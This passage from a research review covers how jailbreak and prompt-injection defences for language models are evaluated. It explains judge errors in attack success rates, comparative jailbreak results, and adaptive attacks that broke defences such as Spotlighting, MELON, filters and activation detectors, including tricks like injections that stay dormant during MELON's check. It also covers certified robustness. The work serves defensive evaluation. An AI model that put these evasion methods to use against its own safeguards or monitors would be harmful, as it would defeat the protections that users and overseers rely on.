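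An attacker can also learn from failures and improve later tries. But the remaining requests are harder, because attacks succeed on the easy ones first. Franco ran Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) for up to three rounds per request, and 364 of the 670 successes against Fable 5.1 came in the first round. Outside the laboratory, a provider may also suspend an account after a string of suspicious messages. It is therefore safer to measure success at the relevant number of tries than to calculate it from a single try. Some evaluators instead report the resources an attacker needs for each success.

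### Errors by judge models

Evaluators usually leave the judging to a model because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

measured ASR = t·α + f·(1 − α).

False alarms distort the results most when the model is robust. If 97% of successful attacks (t) and 5% of failed attacks (f) are counted as successes, a model with a true attack success rate of 50% gets a measured rate of 51%. A model with a true rate of 1% gets a measured rate of 5.9%, almost six times the true rate.

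The judge can also make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models each succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of the answers from each model correctly. The measured success rates are nevertheless 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, because most of the judge's errors are false positives on the first and false negatives on the second.

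*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task identified 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. It would therefore overstate the ASR by about 17%. Three general chat models identified between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, and the worst would have given an ASR less than a tenth of the true rate.

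Repeated attempts produce more false alarms as well as more successes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success, even if the model never complies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that such errors are common. The researchers attacked four open models and collected 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers agreed on only 1,437 (22%), even though they counted any real attempt to comply as harmful, accurate or not. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries thousands of random variations, went from the most successful attack to the least successful once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

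They then tested four other judges on a balanced sample of these answers, and on average the judges did little better than guessing. The sample leaves out plain refusals, which judges recognise easily, so their accuracy on all answers would be much higher. Taking a vote among the judges may not help, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

A defence can exploit the judge too. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme defence that runs the evaluators' own judge on every answer and blocks whatever it flags. Its measured ASR would be zero, however many harmful answers the judge missed. AgentDojo avoids these problems by checking an agent's actions with ordinary code, but no such check exists for whether text is harmful.

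### Seven models, three rankings

Niloy and Rahaman show how much a ranking can depend on the judge. They sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven older open models and scored the answers in two ways. A simple rule counted an answer as a success if it had at least 50 characters and contained no standard refusal phrase. A language model, Phi-4, also labelled each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused.

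| Model | Simple rule | Phi-4: harmful or partly harmful | Phi-4: harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama 3.1 is the most vulnerable model by the simple rule, the second most robust if partly harmful answers count as successful attacks, and the most robust if they don't. Much of the difference arises because the rule only recognised refusals written with straight apostrophes. Llama 3.1 wrote at least 49 of its refusals with curly ones, which the rule counted as successful attacks. Correcting for those alone would reduce its attack success rate under the rule from 40.8% to about 21%.

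The Phi-4 figures are not settled either. Niloy and Rahaman have not validated them against human labels, and a first check by a non-expert found much less harm than the figures indicate. Phi-4 also scored its own answers, using only the first 500 characters of each.

### Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Franco's study of three Claude models is much more careful about judging. It uses 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories. Five judge models from five other companies reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 first and added Fable 5.1 some months later.

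All three models faced TAP and a second attack, in which an attacking model rewrote the request once, using persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority, without seeing how the target responded.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both attacks, at least four judges agree** | **5.76%** | **2.72%** | **8.19%** |
| TAP only | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion only | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
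| Both attacks, at least one judge | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Both attacks, all five judges | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

With 15,652 attempts on each model, the sampling error in the combined rates is at most about half a percentage point. Fable 5 had the lowest rate no matter how many judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two judges were enough, but a lower rate when three or more had to agree. The judges differed widely, with Gemini 3.8 Flash confirming 20.0% of the apparent successes and GPT-6 Astra Pro confirming 66.5%.

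The combined rates average two attacks that define an attempt differently. A TAP attempt is a whole search involving many prompts, while a persuasion attempt is a single prompt. A rate of 8.19% is therefore neither the chance that one message works nor the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds. Someone who used both attacks on every request would have succeeded against Fable 5.1 on at least 8.75% of them, and on as many as 16.4% if the two attacks never succeeded on the same request.

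An attack success rate also depends on the mix of requests in the test. On cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 had a rate of 9.24%, compared with 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's worst subcategory was psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. Fable 5 had the highest rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A company that cares mainly about one of these risks might choose a different model from the one with the lowest average rate.

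Fable 5's rate is low partly because it gave no answer to nearly half the attempts. Among attempts that drew an answer, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. The gap for persuasion remained, with success rates of 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively. Franco concludes that the models differ much more in their resistance to persuasion than to search. That seems right, but giving no answer still protects against misuse, and the three models answered different sets of prompts.

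It is less certain that Fable 5.1 is easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a better attacker cannot explain everything, since TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. But a better attacker might well write more persuasive prompts, and the gap between the two models is largest for persuasion. Franco has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question.

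Franco considers all the rates lower bounds, because the judges checked only answers that an automatic scorer had already flagged. The rates could still be too high if the judges make the same mistakes, and nobody has checked a large sample by hand. In a small sample that Franco read, about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened like refusals and then supplied what the attacker had asked for. A judge that reads only the opening would miss these answers.

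The study shows that an automated attacker running on an open model could get all three Claude models to give answers that several other companies' models classified as harmful. It doesn't show how often real attackers succeed. Franco reached the models through a programming interface, without the extra filters and monitoring that a finished product may have. The attackers in the study also had no human help.

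### Do successful jailbreaks give useful answers?

A jailbreak can get past a refusal and still give the attacker a bad answer. Few people have the expertise to judge answers to harmful questions directly, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. For example, they trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths problems, then jailbroke them and checked their answers. They also reworded maths problems to be about bombs so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them. They kept a reworded problem only if the model could solve a matching version about something like unicorns, to make sure the rewording had not made it harder.

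They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy.

The jailbroken model's accuracy is calculated only on the problems it doesn't refuse. If a model normally solves 90% of the problems but only 45% of those it answers under a jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

The eight jailbreaks tested differed widely in their "tax", the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, caused almost no loss. PAIR and TAP, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, reduced accuracy on mathematics by as much as 92%. Some jailbreaks with similar attack success rates had very different taxes, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the difference.

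A May 2026 study from Anthropic found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models, so the results above may understate the danger of jailbreaking those models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

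Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, which explains much of the difference. The weaker models often failed to decode the question, so they couldn't answer it. The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the set that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the set that depended least.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues had already found that some jailbreaks barely reduce the quality of a model's answers, and that PAIR and TAP reduce it most. Zhu and colleagues tested only fixed templates and ciphers, not attacks like PAIR and TAP. How much TAP degrades a current model's answers is therefore unknown, as is the quality of the answers that Franco's attacks obtained.

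Zhu and colleagues may also have somewhat overstated how much capability an attacker would get. For each jailbreak and set of questions, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the one that produced the most correct answers. A real attacker who doesn't know the answers can't choose that way. Answering multiple-choice questions is also easier than carrying out a long project. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without the usual refusals lost 40% of its performance under a subset of the jailbreaks. Still, newer models will probably lose less, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.

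## Why do defences that pass benchmarks fail against attackers who adapt?

Researchers often test a defence on attacks designed before it existed. Real attackers can study the defence first and look for what it misses. Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works, a principle they trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. The defender may keep a key or the result of a random choice secret, but the system must stay secure even if the attacker learns everything else. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester therefore fixes the defence first and then designs an attack against it.

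### Image defences that hid their weakness

Defences for image classifiers have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as resistant to attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on depriving the attacker of useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and reduced the accuracy of the seventh to 55%.

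A defence can hide gradients without making the classifier harder to fool. Suppose it rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent (PGD) can't use it to choose how to alter the image. Altered images that fool the classifier still exist, but PGD no longer finds them.

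Athalye and colleagues restored the search with an approximation. Let g be the step that cleans up the image and f the function the attacker wants to raise, such as the classifier's loss. Because g(x) is close to x, the attacker can run the whole defence forwards but calculate the gradient as if g changed nothing:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x).

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. One of the papers had reported accuracy above 60% for its best clean-up methods, and the new attack reduced that accuracy to zero.

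Some defences resize or pad the image at random, so the gradient differs on every run, but an attacker can average it over many random draws. One such defence had a reported accuracy of 32.8% under the strongest attack its developers tried. They thought an attack over a wide range of random choices was computationally impossible, but averaging reduced the accuracy to zero.

Researchers responded by running adaptive tests of their own. Almost no papers on image defences did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from leading conferences, most of which added no robustness.

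The developers of the thirteen defences had often tested them with attacks that had broken other defences, without adapting those attacks. Some had optimised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search could have produced an image that the classifier still labelled correctly. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. But no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and the team concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing.

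Researchers still propose defences that interfere with gradients. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that misleads attackers who estimate gradients by sending queries. It resisted two adaptive attacks better than two competing defences did, but both attacks came from earlier work, so the criticism from 2020 also applies to it.

### Training against a moving attacker

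The two ICLR defences whose claims survived both used adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks on itself. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training, in the version by Mądry and colleagues, solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no pixel changes by more than ε.

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most damaging change δ to an image x with the correct label y. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses weights that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, the developer runs PGD against the current model, updates the weights so that the model classifies the altered images correctly, and repeats, so the attacks change as the model does.

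Training on a fixed list replaces the inner search with a few attacks that the developer has prepared. The model can learn to handle those and remain just as vulnerable to others, which a new search will find. A weak search inside the training loop has a similar effect. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences that hid gradients, also used adversarial training, but with a weak attack. Its developers reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' training achieved without the encoding.

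*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training is difficult to apply to large models, protects poorly against kinds of change not included in the training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

Adversarial training also takes much more compute for language models, because token-swapping searches such as GCG are much slower than PGD. Developers have therefore often trained language models on fixed collections of attacks. OpenAI's GPT-Red, in which an attacker and several defenders train against each other, comes closer to the min-max formula.

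### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in October 2025 and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The defences were of four kinds, and the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

- Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting adds markers that help the model tell the user's request from outside material, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds wording optimised to prevent harmful answers.
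- Training defences change the model itself. The study covered Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
- Filters are separate models that block suspicious text. The study covered Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate.

The researchers also used four kinds of attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and human contestants. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The table shows the results of the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office, travel and messaging tasks. The search could send up to 800 queries per test case.

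| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | User tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
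| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The other defences did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time, while the search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, 98% against RPO, and in every case tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task from the one assigned, and the model did it with over 80% accuracy, about what an undefended model would achieve.

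The study's starkest contrast is for Spotlighting, where the attack success rate rises from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to above 95% under the search. But the 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign, and only 5% of the fixed attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign without it. On Gemini, Spotlighting gave hardly any protection even against the fixed attacks. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have got a perfect score in a benchmark run on that model.

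Successful attacks exploited the assumption behind each defence. Prompt Sandwiching draws the model's attention back to the user's task, so the attacker presented the malicious action as a step needed to complete that task. Filters flag suspicious wording, so the attacker wrote what looked like a routine company policy. A filter strict enough to block such text would also block many genuine documents.

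MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats them as caused by outside text. On the Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about this check. When the attacking model was given the design, it wrote injections that took effect only when the agent was not summarising, and the rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret would have prevented relatively few of the attacks.

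On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the human contestants together succeeded in all of them and the search succeeded in 69%. However, only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Each search was also run only once, and results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have narrowed the gap.

### Defences that read a model's activations

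Some defences examine a model's internal activations instead of its text. An attacker with the weights can optimise inputs against these defences directly, by calculating how each change to the input affects the activations. Rewording a request seems less likely to fool them, because the model still has to process the request's meaning.

Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers. Derya and Sunar (2026) recount in *Revisiting JBShield* that Schwinn and Geisler broke both released models every time by making three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation. That attack alters the numbers that represent the input words, so it needs access to the model's weights, but Nasr and colleagues reached 100% success with ordinary text. Bailey and colleagues evaded several activation-based detectors by optimising for both a harmful answer and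 activations that look harmless.

JBShield, another defence of this kind, uses a prompt's activations to score how much it resembles harmful requests and how much it resembles known jailbreaks. It flags the prompt only if both scores are high. Its developers reported that an adaptive attack on Llama 3 8B had a 0% success rate. Derya and Sunar could not reproduce that test because the JBShield paper did not describe the attack in enough detail.

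An adaptive attack on JBShield changes what GCG optimises, so that the suffix weakens the model's tendency to refuse and lowers the harmfulness score. JBShield flags a prompt only when both its harmfulness and jailbreak scores are high, so the attacker can ignore the jailbreak score, which stayed high on every prompt. The attack succeeded on 53.4% of the requests for which the search produced a suffix, or 47 of all 100 requests. A simpler attack that only lowered the harmfulness score also succeeded on 47 of the 100. Recalibrating JBShield didn't fix the problem, and one recalibrated version did worse, with an attack success rate of 64.1%.

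Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations align with the model's "refusal direction" for each of the last five tokens at three layers. It flags a prompt if these 15 numbers are unusual compared with those of both ordinary harmless requests and ordinary harmful ones. RTV caught all 164 of the prompts written to beat JBShield. When the attacker knew every detail of RTV, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps.

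The worst case is probably higher than that 7%. The search stopped after 600 steps, and most attempts used nearly all of them. The printed formula for the attack may also contain an error. If the attacker minimises it, as in the paper's other attacks, the term meant to make a prompt look harmless makes it look more harmful. This could be a misprint, but the same mistake in the code would make the test much too weak. RTV also missed 42% of the prompts written by PAIR, which uses ordinary language and no knowledge of the defence. Not every missed prompt would have produced a harmful answer, but an attacker might do better with PAIR than with the attack designed for RTV.

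### What has held up since

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to resist prompt injection. The model answers requests accompanied by text that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model then scores how likely each token of the answer would be if the injection were absent. Training raises the probability of tokens that score high and lowers that of the others. Earlier methods score each answer as a whole, so they cannot separate the good and bad parts of an answer that completes the user's task and then follows the injected instruction.

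Peng and colleagues tested defences on Qwen3.6-27B against fixed attacks, a simple adaptive attack that imitates the model's own formatting markers, and PISmith, which trains a separate attacking model against each defence. PISmith had ten tries at each of 1,024 examples.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Simple adaptive attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
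| Training on whole-answer rewards | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

Meta-SecAlign appears more robust against the simple adaptive attack than against the fixed ones, but it fails almost completely against the trained attacker, so an attack can be adaptive and still be too weak to reveal a defence's flaws.

SecOPD also complicates the argument about fixed lists, because it was trained only on simple injections prepared in advance, yet it withstood PISmith, an attacker trained specifically against it. Either better feedback during training can make up for weak training attacks, or PISmith was not strong enough to expose the problem. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning may struggle when it rarely succeeds, because it has few rewards to learn from. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues gave their search written feedback and a score from 1 to 10. On AgentDojo,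 Peng and colleagues used only a fixed attack, which succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign had a similar score before the search broke it, so SecOPD's robustness in agents remains unknown. Peng and colleagues say that future attacks may break it.

Other defences leave the model unchanged and restrict what it can do. Progent, for example, checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks on a small Qwen model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote by hand to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an attacker who knew about the defence could have done better by using AgentDojo's attacks. The researchers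 call their result one small-scale data point and note that this class of defences has not yet had the systematic adaptive testing that broke the others.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that no adaptive attacker with ten tries authorised an action the rules forbade in any of 30 scenarios. Some attackers did change the model's text, for instance by turning an answer into a haiku.

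### How much a successful or failed attack proves

Athalye and colleagues argue that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack will work. This applies to claims that a defence cannot be broken, but most papers claim only a low attack success rate, which a single success does not refute. Nasr and colleagues did refute such claims by raising success rates from near zero to above 90%.

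Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A failed attack is still evidence of robustness, and the evidence is stronger the harder people tried. The model that Mądry and colleagues released in 2017 kept 47% accuracy when Athalye and colleagues attacked it in 2018, and about 44% under the later and stronger AutoAttack. Years of attempts by skilled people have changed the estimate very little, which is a good reason to believe it. No language-model defence has a comparable record.

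### Is such a powerful attacker realistic?

Nasr and colleagues judge defences by an attacker who has almost unlimited computing power and knows exactly how each defence works, because they want to know whether the defences work, not how difficult they are to break. This may seem unfair, since real attackers have limited money and time, and a provider can suspend their accounts. But a defence that can be broken in a day on a rented cluster lacks the safety margin of good encryption, which would take more computing power to break than anyone has. Athalye and colleagues add that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a model more robust.

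This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, since making attacks harder does deter some people. But the attacks that broke these defences needed few resources. Successful searches against Gemini with Spotlighting took a median of 14 queries. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) ran their attacks on one consumer graphics card, used a laptop to judge the answers, and spent about four minutes on each request. Their attacker was a small open model that had ten tries per request and wasn't told which defence it faced.

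| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5 7B, ten tries | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed prompts | Llama 3.1 8B, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The self-reminder tells the model to decline harmful requests. The layered defence combines it with Spotlighting and has the model review its answer before releasing it. On Llama, there was no real difference between the self-reminder and Spotlighting on the fixed prompts, but Spotlighting failed almost twice as often when the attacker had ten tries. A developer who relied on the fixed benchmark could easily have chosen the worse defence.

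Most of the increase came from repeated attempts, and little came from learning from the replies. In a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, the attacker broke the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and 41 when it couldn't. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that making refusals less informative would help little. Some tests described as adaptive may therefore measure the effect of repeated attempts more than the attacker's ability to adapt.

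What an attacker knows about a defence can still affect whether the attack succeeds. When Nasr and colleagues tested filters, the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a real service would have no reason to reveal. Their results are best read as showing what happens when an attacker has a copy of the filter, which anyone can get if its weights are public.

### What a partial defence is worth

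A defence may still stop many attackers even if a determined one can beat it. When attackers had ten tries, the layered defence reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama from 47.7% to 11.7%. In the human contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions on one task from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on. But attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), perhaps because contestants reused ideas that had already worked.

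How much a defence helps also depends on the attack. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 reduced the success rate of one adaptive jailbreak method only from 98% to 97.9%, but that of another from 50% to 39.9%. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested a guard for AI agents against attacks refined to beat it. The guard reduced the success rate of privacy attacks from 43.3% to 8.3%, but that of "specification integrity" attacks only from 53.3% to 43.3%.

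Defences that only partly protect a model can still make it less useful. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard each cut the share of user tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. The layered defence made Llama refuse 25.6% of harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones, up from 8.0%. Adding more defences of the same kind may help little, because they tend to miss the same attacks. On Qwen, 73% of the requests that got past Spotlighting also got past the self-reminder, while the check on the answer caught attacks that both had missed.

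A partial defence is therefore worth having where one successful attack does limited harm, or where the provider can detect and stop repeated attempts, but it is not a good reason to give an agent access to something irreplaceable.

### A protocol for adaptive evaluation

These failures suggest what a credible test should include.

1. Make a claim that someone could refute. State what the attacker knows and can change, how many tries the attacker gets, and what counts as success. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy within a stated ε under full white-box access.
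2. Finish the defence before attacking it. If the results lead to a change, attack the new version from scratch, much as one would need fresh test data after tuning a model.
3. Attack the undefended model with the same method and budget. This shows how much protection the defence adds. Include an attacker who gets the same number of tries but no feedback, to separate persistence from adaptation.
4. Design the attack for this defence. Give the attacker the design and any scores the defence computes, attack the whole system together, and look for a single part whose failure would bring down the rest. Check that a better score for the attacker really means a more successful attack.
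5. Use several kinds of attacker, including people, and count a case as broken if any of them succeeds. Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks with three attacking models together as with the best one alone.
6. Check that the attack is working. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a fixed one, white-box access should help, and a larger budget should never reduce success. On images, an attacker with no limit on pixel changes should always succeed. If any of these checks fails, the attack needs repair before its results mean anything.
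7. Raise the budget until success levels off, and report the whole curve along with false refusals and lost usefulness. Say which parts went untested, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does for one defence that its budget did not allow it to attack adaptively. Then release the defence in a form that other people can easily try to break.

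## Can resistance to attack be proved?

An adaptive test covers only the attacks that somebody tried, while a certificate is a mathematical guarantee against every attack in a stated set, including ones nobody has invented yet. For an image classifier, it usually guarantees that a particular image will keep the same label after any change up to a certain size. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that failing to find an attack never provides such a guarantee, however long the search.

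A certificate guarantees that no permitted attack can change an image's label, but the label may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and with a guarantee. Most methods sometimes fail to certify an image even though no permitted attack could change its label, so a missing certificate is not evidence that an attack exists.

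### Randomised smoothing

It is very hard to prove properties of a large neural network directly. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoided this problem by turning any classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier that decides by vote, and proving a property of the vote instead.

1. Make many copies of the image x and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.
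2. Run f on every copy and answer with the class that gets the most votes.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower bound pA on the chance that f picks the winning class on a noisy copy, and an upper bound pB on the chance that it picks any one other class.
4. Compute the radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change to x shorter than R, where the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, this gives

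R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

The proof works because changing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new distributions of copies overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. For the worst classifier that fits these votes, a change of length r lowers the winner's share to Φ(2.33 − r/0.5), which reaches one half when r is 1.16. The proof uses no other facts about f, so it works for a network of any size.

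A radius of 1.16 is small. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by eight. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour picture would move each value by less than one step. RobustBench lets attackers change every value in an ImageNet picture by four steps, which is a length of about 6.1 at this size. The certificate wouldn't cover that change or most visible stickers.

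More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and got 67% of ordinary images right. For a radius of 3.0, those figures were 12% and 44%. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds on a graphics card. Because the votes were only a sample, each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

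### Certificates for prompts

There is no equally natural way to measure the size of a change to text, so certificates for prompts cover particular kinds of editing. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), the attacker may add up to d tokens to a harmful request. The defence, erase-and-check, deletes tokens in every way that could undo the attack, runs a safety filter on each version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One version must be the original request, so if the filter flags the original, the defence blocks the request whichever permitted tokens are added.

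The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. The figures below are for a prompt of 100 tokens, including up to 20 added by the attacker.

| Permitted attack | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Tokens added at the end | 21 |
| One block of tokens added anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Tokens scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of harmful prompts. The defence also let through 97% of safe prompts when it checked for up to 20 tokens added at the end. A small classifier trained for the task did better, certifying 100% of harmful prompts and letting through 98% of safe ones. The certified figures are the shares of plain harmful requests that each filter recognised, so the researchers did not need to run any attacks to obtain them.

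The guarantee covers the suffixes produced by GCG, the token-swapping attack. It doesn't cover paraphrases, because the attacker has replaced words and deletion can't restore the originals. It doesn't cover persuasion either. An attacker who invents a research project or splits the request over several innocent-looking messages has written a new request, and the filter may not flag any part of it as harmful. PAIR and TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, can therefore succeed without violating the guarantee.

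SmoothLLM, another method from 2023, is closer to randomised smoothing. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working once enough of its characters have changed. This is plausible for GCG's strings, but a few typing errors don't stop a paragraph from being persuasive. Best-of-N jailbreaking uses random character changes as its attack. SmoothLLM also has to run the model on every copy, so ten copies take roughly ten times as much computation as one answer.

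Some earlier certificates for text classifiers cover attacks that swap words for synonyms from a fixed list. This includes light paraphrasing, but not a rewritten sentence or a new argument.

### Outvoting poisoned data

Voting can also protect a model against poisoned training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of k groups, based only on the example's content. It trains a separate classifier on each group, and the classifiers vote on every new input. A poisoned example ends up in only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

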